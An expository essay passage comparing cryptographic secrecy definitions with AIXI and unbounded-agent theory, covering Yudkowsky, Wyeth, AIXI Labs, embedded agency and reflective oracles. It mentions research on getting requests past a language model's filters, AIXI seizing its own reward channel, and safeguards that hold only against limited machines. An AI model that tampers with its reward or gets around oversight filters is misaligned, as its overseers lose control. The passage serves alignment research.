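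For some problems in number theory, typical cases are as hard as the worst ones. Suppose a box can tell squares from non-squares, among the numbers in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme for a given $n$, with only 51% accuracy. To classify a particular number $q$, one can multiply it by many random squares. The products are random squares if $q$ is a square and random non-squares if it isn't, so comparing the box's answers on them with its answers on known squares shows almost certainly whether $q$ is a square. For that $n$, the problem is therefore either hard for almost every number or easy for all of them. Goldwasser and Micali then reduced the security of whole messages to that of single bits. Suppose $m_0$ is changed into $m_1$ one bit at a time. If the messages are 1,000 bits long and an attacker's answers differ by ten percentage points between encryptions of $m_0$ and $m_1$, then changing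 some single bit must shift the answers by at least a hundredth of a percentage point, which gives a way to guess an encrypted bit slightly better than chance. The guarantee for the whole message is thus 1,000 times weaker here than the guarantee for a single bit, and the designer has to compensate with longer keys.

Designers of private-key systems have more freedom, because any one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom generator. Conversely, a generator with a long output is itself one-way, since anyone who could recover its seeds could also tell its output from random bits. So standard private-key cryptography exists if and only if one-way functions do, and these functions also limit how well an efficient machine can predict. Many schemes therefore rest on a single assumption, which many people have an incentive to refute.

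### Six requirements

The definition and its proof have six parts, and each can go wrong independently of the others.

| Requirement | Perfect secrecy | The million-bit pad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected property | Seeing the ciphertext changes no probability the attacker assigns to any message | Seeing the ciphertext doesn't help the attacker guess anything about the message |
| Attacker's access | The method, the prior and one ciphertext | The same |
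| Attacker's compute bound | None | $2^{80}$ steps, say |
| Tolerated failure | Zero | An edge of $2^{-40}$, say |
| Hardness assumption | None | No test within the bound tells $G$'s output from random |
| Reduction | None; counting keys proves the result | An attacker becomes a test, with the same edge and a million extra operations |

Shannon's definition specified the protected property and the attacker's access. It also set the attacker's compute to infinity and the tolerated failure to zero, so nobody had to choose a number for either. He could prove the one-time pad secret outright, so he needed no hardness assumption or reduction, although he described both in his remark about laborious problems. Later cryptographers kept the attacker's access and restated the protected property as a claim about guessing. They had to add a finite compute bound, a nonzero tolerance for failure, a hardness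 assumption and a reduction.

A proof of secrecy doesn't guarantee that messages arrive unaltered. With the million-bit pad, an attacker who knows that the message reads "erase file 7" can flip four bits of the ciphertext so that the receiver reads "erase file 8", and the proof remains valid. Diffie and Hellman, who used this message as an example, pointed out that a system for privacy won't in general prevent such mischief. The attacker's access is also easy to misjudge. If the two parties use the same seed for a second message and the attacker learns the first one from a press release, the attacker can XOR the first message with its ciphertext to obtain $G(s)$ and read the second message without breaking the generator. The scheme is then insecure even though the compute bound and the assumption haven't changed.

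In *Cryptography and AI*, the cryptographer Vaikuntanathan gives machine learning researchers much the same list: what access the adversary has, what the adversary wants, what counts as success, and then definitions, hard problems and proofs by reduction. One of his examples is a program that condenses a picture to a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers, as Apple's NeuralHash did. An attacker shouldn't be able to find two very different inputs that the program maps close together, or two similar ones that it maps far apart. A plain random linear map fails this test if the attacker knows the map, because compression sends some non-zero inputs to zero and the attacker can find them with linear algebra. Vaikuntanathan and his co-authors restrict the inputs to a grid and prove that, within a stated margin, no efficient attacker can find such pairs. The usual cryptographic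 assumptions weren't enough for the proof, so they introduced a new one about random matrices, which Vaikuntanathan invites others to break.

He also lists alignment among the problems, but there he gets stuck earlier, at the definition. Several groups have shown how to get forbidden requests and answers past the filters around a language model. In one of these results, the model only needs to be more powerful than the filter. He comments on these results that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". Alignment still needs a definition of the property to be protected, which Shannon had given cryptography before anyone looked for a hardness assumption.

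## The case for defining the unbounded agent first

Some researchers look for the missing definition by first assuming unlimited computing power. They want to describe exactly what an agent is and what would make it safe, then adapt that description to real machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, calls this method unbounded analysis. His main example is Shannon's paper on chess.

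### Poe, Shannon and the chess machine

In the 1830s the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that appeared to play chess by clockwork, was a sensation. Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued in an essay that a person was hiding inside it. He also argued, as Yudkowsky discusses in *Unbounded analysis*, that no clockwork could play chess. In arithmetic, Poe wrote, each step follows necessarily from the last, so gears can carry out the steps, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and even if the machine's own moves did, the opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them. Poe thought this amounted to a mathematical proof that a mind was operating the Turk.

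Poe had noticed that chess is hard for a machine because there are so many possible moves and replies. A smaller game shows where he went wrong. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one or two counters wins at once. A player who faces three loses, because any move leaves the opponent with one or two, so a player who faces four should take one. This calculation doesn't require predicting the opponent's move. The position doesn't determine that move, but it does determine which moves are possible, and a machine can check them all.

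In 1950 Shannon described the same procedure for chess. The rule that a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move makes every game finite, so a machine could in principle follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. The calculation has the same structure as the AIXI formula, except that the machine's best move alternates with the opponent's best reply rather than with an average over what the environment might do. Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ lines of play. A machine that checked $10^{18}$ of them per second would need $10^{102}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

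Shannon then described methods for real machines, such as searching a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions by counting pieces. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. This took faster hardware and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move the program has already examined. Pruning is correct in the sense that it gives the same value as Shannon's full search to the same depth.

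### Unlimited computing power as a test

Shannon described how a computer could play chess by exhaustive search in 1950, 47 years before a machine beat the world champion. Poe was further from a solution because he didn't know what kind of work a chess machine would have to do. Yudkowsky's central claim is that if nobody can solve a problem with infinite computing power, nobody can solve it with less. This is nearly a tautology, since any program that runs on a laptop would also run on a bigger computer, but it is more useful as a test. If researchers can't write down a program that would do the job on an impossibly large computer, faster hardware and clever shortcuts won't help them, because they don't know what they are trying to compute.

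Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who writes that the ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and who gives ideal goodness a Greek letter so that the paper looks formal. A programmer who tries to build it writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, uses random numbers as placeholders for goodness, and then discovers that they have nothing to replace them with. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is in this state, since nobody knows how to write a program that would be a nice AI even on a computer too large to physically exist. A formula for a machine that maximises human values would have the same problem if it had a symbol for those values but no way to compute them.

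He also leaves out limits because realistic details make it harder for people to agree on what an idea implies. Another reason is that he expects very capable systems to have fewer quirks than weak ones. Early chess programs had quirks that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones, to a human eye, just make good moves, so an idealised agent might be a better guide to a strong AI than a weak AI is. His last reason was that "current" AI systems were too simple to show the behaviour that worried him. This reason has aged worst, since "current" meant a decade ago, as one reader noted under the essay, and some researchers now working on AIXI intend to test their ideas on language models.

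*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) compares Solomonoff's work on prediction to Shannon's work on chess. Assuming infinite computing power, Shannon explained how to play perfect chess, and Solomonoff explained how to find the hypotheses that best fit the facts. One speaker in the dialogue calls Solomonoff's method a "gold-standard ideal" for predicting sequences.

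Solomonoff (2009) defends his method on more practical grounds in *Algorithmic Probability*, arguing that its uncomputability does no harm and is even desirable. He calls a prediction method complete if it eventually finds any regularity in the data. No computable method is complete, for the reason Putnam gave, so anyone who wants completeness has to approximate something uncomputable. The ideal also gives a way to compare models without computing the full mixture. We add the length of each model's program to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the data, and prefer the model with the lower total. Take 1,000 bits of which 700 are zeros. A fair-coin model needs 1,000 bits to encode the data, and a model that gives each zero a probability of 0.7 needs about 881. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its total is still 99 bits lower.

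Solomonoff accepted that no one can know how far an approximation is from the ideal. He recommended estimating future errors with standard techniques such as cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from it. Those techniques work just as well for models developed without his theory, so the ideal provides a way to rank models but adds little to the estimate of error.

*Unbounded analysis* never mentions secrecy, and neither do the 2026 arguments for AIXI below, so the comparison between AIXI and perfect secrecy is better treated as a proposal to test than as a position these writers hold. Shannon's chess paper is a closer match in one respect, because the player has the unlimited computer, as the agent does in AIXI, while in his secrecy paper only the attacker has it.

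### Deconfusion

MIRI calls the purpose of such work deconfusion. In the institute's 2018 research update, Nate Soares, then its executive director, described this as reaching the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of infinity. At ten he couldn't think coherently about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

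Not everyone who works on AIXI finds this motive convincing. In *"We are confused about agency"*, Cole Wyeth (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo co-advised by Hutter, puts the chance that "confused" is the wrong description at about 65%. Statistics, economics, decision theory and other fields already share many concepts for describing agents. He suspects that agency, like biological life, has some general principles and a great variety of mechanisms. He would rather name narrower confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it, which alignment researchers call corrigibility. In the discussion that followed, he agreed that people are confused about alignment, and called this a narrower and more useful statement.

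Wyeth also wrote there that the standard theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility, works well for ideal agents, but that he doesn't expect a very clean theory for bounded ones. If he is right, AIXI may have no bounded successor as neat as Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secrecy. One commenter replied that flaws in a theory usually point to a better one, and that a comprehensive account of bounded agents should turn into the unbounded one as the bound grows. Wyeth answered that this only describes what a clean theory would look like if there were one. His logic is right, but cryptography offers a precedent. Removing the limit on the attacker's computation in the two-message test for a private-key cipher, and setting the tolerated edge to zero, gives a condition equivalent to Shannon's.

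### An agent whose faults people could point to

Yudkowsky counts AIXI as one of the turning points in alignment theory. It was the first complete specification of an unbounded agent, so people could point to a misaligned agent that was precisely defined. Before that, anyone who warned that a proposed AI would do something terrible could expect its designer to reply that they hadn't meant it that way. That reply no longer worked when someone observed that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, the input through which it receives rewards, because AIXI's formula determines what it does.

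AIXI is an exact formula for an agent that goes wrong, which gives researchers a shared example of the problem but doesn't define an agent that goes right. Arbital's *AIXI* describes an agent that could, to a first approximation, solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could. Researchers can judge a safeguard against very capable machines by considering whether it would hold against AIXI, which makes AIXI closer to Shannon's unlimited attacker than to his cipher.

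### Chess search is finite and Solomonoff induction is not

In a reply to the dialogue, the LessWrong commenter gjm called the comparison between Solomonoff and Shannon "a bit fishy" and pointed out that a full search of chess is finite. Shannon also described a reduced search that hardware of his time could have run to some extent, and a machine that plays even a weak game of chess is enough to refute Poe. A sceptic about mechanical reasoning can object that no possible technology could run Solomonoff's method, but that objection doesn't apply to Shannon's.

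Restricting Solomonoff's method to programs below a certain length makes it finite, but gjm argues that any limit high enough to be useful would require more computation than the observable universe could have done in its lifetime. Even at 300 bits, the length of about 38 characters of text, there are $2^{300}$ possible strings, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, while the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

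gjm splits the route from ignorance to a working program into stages: no idea at all, a method that needs infinite computation, one that needs an absurd but finite amount, and so on down to one that runs on real hardware. Solomonoff took the first step on this route, and gjm considers it a smaller advance than the one from Poe to Shannon. The one-time pad never had to make the journey, since two people with a coin can run it.

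Another commenter, NunoSempere, replied that a useful cut-down version of Solomonoff's predictor already exists in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people look up the first few terms of a sequence to find a rule that generates it. The encyclopedia predicts by going through a list of hypotheses, but people compiled that list, and finding good hypotheses is the hard part. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the main point. In the dialogue, his advocate of Solomonoff induction admits that it "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is".

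John_Maxwell, also commenting on LessWrong, doubted that chess was a typical case. One can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is right. For 20 names there are $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, while a good sorting program needs fewer than 100 comparisons and works quite differently. A commenter who writes as Optimization Process answered that the wasteful method is still a huge improvement on not understanding what sorting is. Both seem right to some degree. The ideal chess program gave the practical one its structure, while the exhaustive sorting method only defines a correct answer. The one-time pad helped later ciphers in another way, by giving their proofs a case in which the attacker's chances are known exactly. It is still an open question which of these roles AIXI could play for a practical agent, and the chess example alone doesn't settle it.

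### When the idealisation removes the problem

Yudkowsky admits that unbounded analysis can go wrong by simplifying away the confusing part of a problem. His example comes from MIRI's work on machines that modify themselves, in which an AI needs to justify trusting that the successor it is about to build will keep its goals. With unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate the successor exactly and approve it if the results were good. But the AI must be larger than the successor to simulate it, so every generation would have to be weaker than the last. Simulation also avoids the hard question of how to trust a mind that one can't predict in detail.

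According to Yudkowsky, the main sign of this failure is a paper that was too easy to write. The remedy is to say exactly what the simplification left out and make it a new requirement. Here, the machine must be able to approve a successor without knowing the successor's exact actions. MIRI's next model used agents that search without limit for logical proofs about their successors. The model was still extremely unrealistic, but nobody knew how to make even that version work. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that it contained at least part of the real problem. Researchers studied it on paper for roughly nine years.

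A related mistake is to represent the confusing part of a problem with a term that no one knows how to compute. AIXI's formula assumes a barrier between the agent and its environment. If the agent can damage its own hardware, a theorist might add a term for the value of its actions' effects on that hardware. Without a way to compute that term, the formula is no longer a specification. All these checks rely on researchers noticing that something is missing, and they can't run the program to find out. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes some errors more likely to survive.

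Cryptography adds a difficulty that he doesn't discuss. Public-key encryption is impossible if everyone has unlimited computing power but, under the usual assumptions, possible if everyone's computing power is limited. A researcher who had insisted on solving the unlimited case first would have proved that there was no solution and stopped. The rule that more computing power can only help holds when the extra power goes to the person solving the problem, but not when an opponent gets more too.

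Alignment may resemble public-key encryption here, because it involves both a machine and the people who check and correct it. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but the people in its environment do not. If a way to keep a machine in check works only because the machine is limited, an analysis that starts from AIXI will probably miss it. Nobody has yet shown that such a method exists for capable agents, so this is a reason not to rely on the unbounded case alone, but it is far from a refutation of starting there.

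### AIXI as a model of present systems

Despite his doubts about deconfusion, Wyeth proposes in the introduction to *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts, that researchers state AIXI's known failings rigorously within the theory and repair many of them there, rather than start again. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, 2026) places the theory about halfway between MIRI's way of thinking and that of machine learning. The theory describes an agent that plans with a learned predictive model, whose workings are mostly opaque, and pursues an explicit reward. Language models are developed in a similar way, since pretraining produces a predictor that nobody can fully understand and the next stage of training uses rewards. Wyeth notes that the match is imperfect, because training on rewards produces behaviour without exposing any explicit planning. He also warns that his career gives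 him an incentive to think well of AIXI.

One commenter's main objection was that AIXI leaves out inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal that its training rewarded, because AIXI has its goal by definition. Wyeth replied that something like this failure can happen to AIXI too, if it starts with too much weight on a false hypothesis about where its rewards come from, though he did not claim that the two failures are the same.

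He also conceded that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems at best asymptotically. He hopes to carry over only the guarantees that still hold despite constant factors, and he thinks such factors would probably spoil an attempt to give a machine exactly the right values. This leads him towards control and corrigibility, where a rough guarantee might still be useful. The proof for the million-bit pad is much more specific, since it covers one key length.

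In July 2026 Wyeth and his colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation funded by the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, among others. Its researchers model a danger or a safeguard in a variant of AIXI and work out what they can prove about it. They then try to apply the result to agents built on language models and test it there. They want to transfer a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The approach draws heavily on Michael Cohen's research into conservative variants of AIXI with safety guarantees. The lab also wants to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence threatens humanity's survival, so that there is a solid argument for a pause sooner. In the longer term it hopes to contribute to deconfusion, much as MIRI did.

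The plan assumes that agents trained on rewards over long horizons become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, a claim the lab acknowledges needs more rigour. A commenter on the announcement agreed that theorists can probably define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think that the systems companies actually train will do so. Developers use reward to signal what they want from a system, whereas in the theory of AIXI, reward is what the agent maximises. The lab's best defence, though modest, is that its researchers would study efficient algorithms with proofs of correctness for equally general environments if any existed. They apparently use AIXI because they don't yet have a bounded successor.

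Another commenter worried that the lab might discover ways to make such agents more capable, and called the agents "by-construction sociopathic". The lab first replied that it studies variants of AIXI as theoretical constructs and doesn't work on approximations. The commenter answered that any real system has to decide in finite time, so any version of AIXI used in one will be an approximation. The lab then said that it wouldn't recommend training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it.

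A longer reply conceded that the worry is "not entirely unfounded", since people who had thought a lot about AIXI or the theory of agents arguably had key roles in the companies that scaled up AI, and a startup called Q Labs wants to build AIXI. (Legg wrote his thesis on AIXI before he co-founded DeepMind.) But it also argued that only useless alignment research is free of this risk, and that engineers usually achieve a capability before theorists can explain it.

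The announcement also defends publishing openly on the grounds that superintelligence will probably arrive too soon for the lab's theory to speed up capabilities. This fits badly with the lab's other plans, because it expects its safeguards to succeed only if there is somewhat more time than that and alignment turns out to be easy. If the theory is too slow to help companies build more capable systems, it may well be too slow to make those systems safer. The work on the scientific case for concern is less affected, since a theorem or an experiment can persuade scientists of a danger before anyone has built a safeguard from it.

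## The objection that AIXI leaves out agents inside their world

AIXI Labs plans to repair AIXI's known failings within the theory. Critics of that approach think nobody can repair the most serious one that way, because AIXI leaves out what makes agency hard to define. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. The world can damage its hardware, and other agents can copy it, predict it or look inside it. AIXI is outside its world and only exchanges symbols with it. If the critics are right, limiting AIXI's computing power would produce a bounded definition that still leaves out agents inside their world.

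In *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that because AIXI sits outside the world, it can't represent damage to its own hardware, and the hypotheses it considers don't include AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI's policy, the rule that turns its history into its next action, is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI is much like a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is running their mind. Hutter invented AIXI, so its inventor and its critics agree on this description, but they disagree about how much it matters and whether the theory can accommodate it.

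Limiting an agent's computing power doesn't by itself make the agent part of the world it models. Suppose an agent considers every program of up to 20 bits and runs each one for 1,000 steps. There are about two million such programs, so each decision takes the agent about two billion steps. None of its hypotheses can run that long, so none can contain a copy of the agent that completes a decision. Allowing each program ten times as many steps doesn't help, because the agent's decisions then take ten times as long too.

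### The anvil problem

A hypothetical robot somehow follows the AIXI formula on a machine in its chest, with an anvil hanging overhead. Pulling a lever would earn the robot one point and drop the anvil on it. The usual complaint is that AIXI would pull the lever because it doesn't represent that machine as itself.

AIXI can represent something like its own end. Suppose the robot has ten steps left and earns 0.5 per step if it leaves the lever alone, for a total of 5. Under one hypothesis, pulling the lever earns 1 and changes nothing else, for a total of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Under another, pulling it earns 1 but the rewards then stop for good, for a total of 1. Both fit the history equally well, because the anvil has never fallen. If the second program needs four extra bits for its clause about the lever, the first has 16/17 of the weight. The expected total from pulling is then about 5.24,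 which is more than 5, so AIXI pulls the lever.

Watching anvils flatten other robots might change this, since a program in which crushed machines stop sending signals could become the simpler account of everything the robot has seen. But AIXI has no way to learn that its own choices come from a machine. Suppose ten lighter blows have each jammed the robot for a minute, during which it went left regardless of the formula's output. Those steps are in the robot's history, but AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given and predict only the percepts (the observations and rewards), so the jams don't change the hypotheses' relative weights unless they also show up in the percepts. When the robot next plans, the formula still takes a maximum over actions at every later step, as if the robot were always going to be free to take the best one.

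Defenders of AIXI reply that every agent has to trust its own workings at some point, since a malfunction could also distort its model of malfunctions. They add that engineers use the ideal gas law although no real gas obeys it exactly. This is a good defence when the agent is clearly separate from its environment, but it is less convincing for a robot under an anvil, because protecting its own body is one of the first things most people would expect of an intelligent agent.

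### An opponent who can read the machine

The formula counts only what passes through the output channel as an action. A physical machine also gives off heat and radio noise, which an opponent with good instruments might use to predict what the machine will do next.

In some games this does AIXI no special harm. If the opponent reads each choice in a guessing game and always wins, AIXI gets no reward whatever it does. A very short program describes that environment, so AIXI learns it quickly. Poker is harder, because the opponent bets before AIXI decides whether to fold. Suppose the opponent bluffs exactly when its instruments show that AIXI would fold. To predict those bets, a hypothesis would have to compute AIXI's next decision, and Leike's proof shows that no program can do this in every case. AIXI can still learn rough patterns in the betting. It can't consider the true explanation and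 conclude from it that the machine needs shielding, although it might stumble on shielding and notice that its results improve.

### Two AIXI agents and the grain of truth

The problem can be stated exactly when the opponent is a second AIXI. Suppose the two play matching pennies, where each shows heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. The first agent's environment consists of the rules and the second agent. The prior weight of this environment is the sum of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over all programs $q$ that generate it. The rules have a short program, but no program computes the second agent's play in every situation, so the sum has no terms and the weight is zero.

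Evidence can't raise a zero weight, because updating only multiplies it by a factor. The bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors, about 0.35 times the complexity of the true source, also becomes infinite, because the true source has no program. The same holds for the second agent. Either agent might still predict the other well, for instance if the other happens to show heads every time, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

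Game theorists had met this difficulty long before. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player in an infinitely repeated game gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, and plays optimally given those beliefs, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. They called the first condition a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that satisfies it, because the best response to the class must also belong to the class.

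A small class of strategies can contain a best response to every mixture of its members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, and defecting gives a player more in any single round, though both do better if both cooperate. One such class consists of all the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect ever after. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, the best response can fall outside the class. After a defection, it may help to cooperate once to find out whether the opponent forgives, and no strategy in the enlarged class does that.

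Enlarging AIXI's hypothesis class fails in the same way. If every hypothesis can use a device that solves the halting problem, the class may be wide enough to include the original AIXI. But an agent that plans over this larger class needs more computing power than its hypotheses have, so the class again excludes the agent itself.

### What a reflective oracle answers

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to build a class that contains its own best responses.

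Each question to the oracle is whether a program $T$, given an input $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a fraction $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$ exactly, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle has more freedom when a program sometimes runs forever. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.3 and no for every $p$ above 0.5, but in between it can give either answer. In effect, it divides the remaining probability of 0.2 between 0 and 1.

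Randomness avoids the contradiction that usually makes such oracles impossible. Suppose $T$ asks the oracle whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A fixed answer would always be wrong, because $T$ would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability $q$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. A random answer is allowed only when that probability equals 1/2, so $q = 1/2$. If $T$ asks about 0.3 instead, $q = 0.7$. A reflective oracle must meet all such conditions for all programs at once, and a fixed-point theorem of the kind John Nash used for equilibria shows that at least one such oracle exists.

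With the oracle, the two players of matching pennies don't need to simulate each other simulating each other. The first player asks the oracle whether the second shows heads with probability above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions determine the probability to within about a thousandth.

The oracle also chooses the action. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the expected future rewards of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

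$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and have the agent ask whether this exceeds 1/2, taking $\alpha$ if the answer is yes and $\beta$ if it is no. With values of 0.6 and 0.5 the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer yes. In an exact tie it may answer either way, and either action is optimal. Ties were one of the two things that made AIXI's exact choices so hard to compute, and here nobody has to detect them.

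The environment from Leike's proof, which gives no reward until the agent acts differently from a copy of itself, also stops being a problem. Suppose the agent knows it is in this environment and has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the copy randomizes independently. If the copy were more likely to choose $\alpha$, the agent would do better to choose $\beta$, but the copy would then choose $\beta$ too. The only consistent solution is for both to choose each action with probability 1/2, so their actions first differ after two steps on average, and the agent then collects its reward.

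Leike and colleagues prove that for a broad range of priors, including a Solomonoff-style one, the best agent for the class of environments with oracle access is itself a program with oracle access. An environment that contains such agents therefore belongs to the class and has positive weight. The class also includes every environment that an ordinary computer can generate. If all the players know the rules and one another's policies, their optimal policies form a Nash equilibrium, even in situations that never come up in play.

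### Games nobody has explained to the players

Players who also have to learn the rules can still get stuck playing badly, even when each has a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. The first player repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails and wins two rounds in three. The second always shows heads and wins one in three. The first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither switches, because each started with a prior that gives very high probability to getting zero reward forever after any departure from its habit, and even one win in three is better than that. The belief is false, but neither player finds out because neither ever departs from its habit.

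Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then draws again. Occasionally it draws an environment that its usual behavior would never have tested. In any computable game, if every player does this, the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1 over time.

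This result doesn't require the agents to know that they are in a game or that other agents exist. But it holds only in the limit, and the agents may learn nothing about situations they never meet. Random exploration can also do irreversible damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that any policy counts as optimal once the agent can no longer affect the world. A robot that is crushed by the anvil while exploring therefore still satisfies the theorem.

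In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper didn't fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known and the players don't use Thompson sampling. They supply the proof and extend the method to any finite number of actions.

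Wyeth and colleagues also explain why older impossibility theorems don't apply. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that if every reward shifts by a tiny random amount, rational players almost never find two actions exactly equal in value. The players therefore almost never randomize, and in matching pennies they can't all predict one another and act rationally. Wyeth and colleagues answer that these shifts, which can be any real number, take the game outside their class, and that the oracle can influence the players' estimates enough to make two values exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but the answer is delicate because the equilibrium in matching pennies depends on an imaginary oracle creating exact ties.

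### How uncomputable the reflective agent is

No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one is computable in the limit. Their procedure lists all questions in order. At stage $k$ it has provisional answers to the first $k$ questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks the answers for contradictions. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and tries other answers. Because each stage has finitely many options, the procedure revises each answer only finitely often, and the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

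Agents that use this oracle are therefore computable in the limit as well. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no one has shown this for AIXI, whose exact choices may not be computable even in the limit. Putting the agent inside its class of hypotheses has made it easier to approximate. Not every reflective oracle is computable in the limit, however, because any probability distribution is computable with the help of some reflective oracle.

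The most demanding assumption is that all players consult the same oracle. Two correct oracles can settle ties and unfinished programs differently, so a player who consults one may mispredict a player who consults the other. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for real players. They tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

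### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective oracles handle opponents as powerful as the agent, but by themselves they don't help the jammed robot, whose problem was that its hypotheses never predict its own actions. The obvious repair is to let the Solomonoff mixture predict both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had mostly assumed that this repair fails, so Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that it does.

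The test case is a very simple environment that returns the agent's last action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero, while the mixture in ordinary AIXI keeps it above a fixed positive number. But those sequences are uncomputable and an adversary chooses them, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. A rescaled mixture, whose probabilities add up to one, does learn every deterministic environment, so the failure is narrower than widely expected.

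Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, including Hutter, combined self-prediction with an oracle in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025). Their hypotheses are whole universes, each a single program that writes actions and percepts in turn on one tape, so the agent is part of what the program generates. The oracle answers questions about the mixture of all these universes, such as whether the next bit after a given history is a 1 with probability above $p$. The universes can consult the same oracle, so its answers must be consistent with a mixture that depends on them. The proof that such an oracle exists again allows random answers when the probability is exactly $p$.

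This restores much of what the anvil problem showed was missing. A universe in which blows make the robot go left now gains weight each time a blow does so, because it predicted those actions. A universe can also stop producing output. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and predicts its own behaviour after that, so its plan can allow for the possibility that it will no longer choose well.

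When an agent predicts itself, its rational choice can also change. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, so the prior gives much more weight to worlds in which agents resemble each other. The agent's own choice then becomes evidence about the others' choices. If, in a prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 when they cooperate and 1 when they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0, an agent that expects its opponent to match its choice with probability $s$ has an expected payoff of $3s$ from cooperating and $s + 5(1-s)$ from defecting. Cooperating is better once $s$ exceeds 5/7. In standard game theory, defection is the only rational choice, even against an exact copy. The framework therefore takes one side in a long-running philosophical dispute.

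One drawback of this framework is that a program must fix how many questions it will ask before writing each bit. This rules out planning over an infinite future, which the older reflective oracles allow. False beliefs can also become harder to correct. Ordinary AIXI can wrongly believe that departing from habit would cause disaster, and an agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also take the departure as a strong sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves safe exploration as an open problem.

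No computer can run this agent either. A computer that could compute the oracle's answers could also compute the mixture's predictions to any precision. But the mixture learns every computable sequence, and by Putnam's argument no computable predictor can do that.

### Has the gap closed?

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach" to embeddedness. Its one serious limitation, in their view, is that it still models intelligence without computational bounds, which leaves open how it would treat an agent that improves itself. Genewein and colleagues, among them Hutter and Wyeth, describe the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence as "theoretically well understood". Wyeth similarly doubts that "confused" is the right word for the state of the field. The results on joint AIXI and on oracles partly support him, because they turned several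 vague complaints into theorems.

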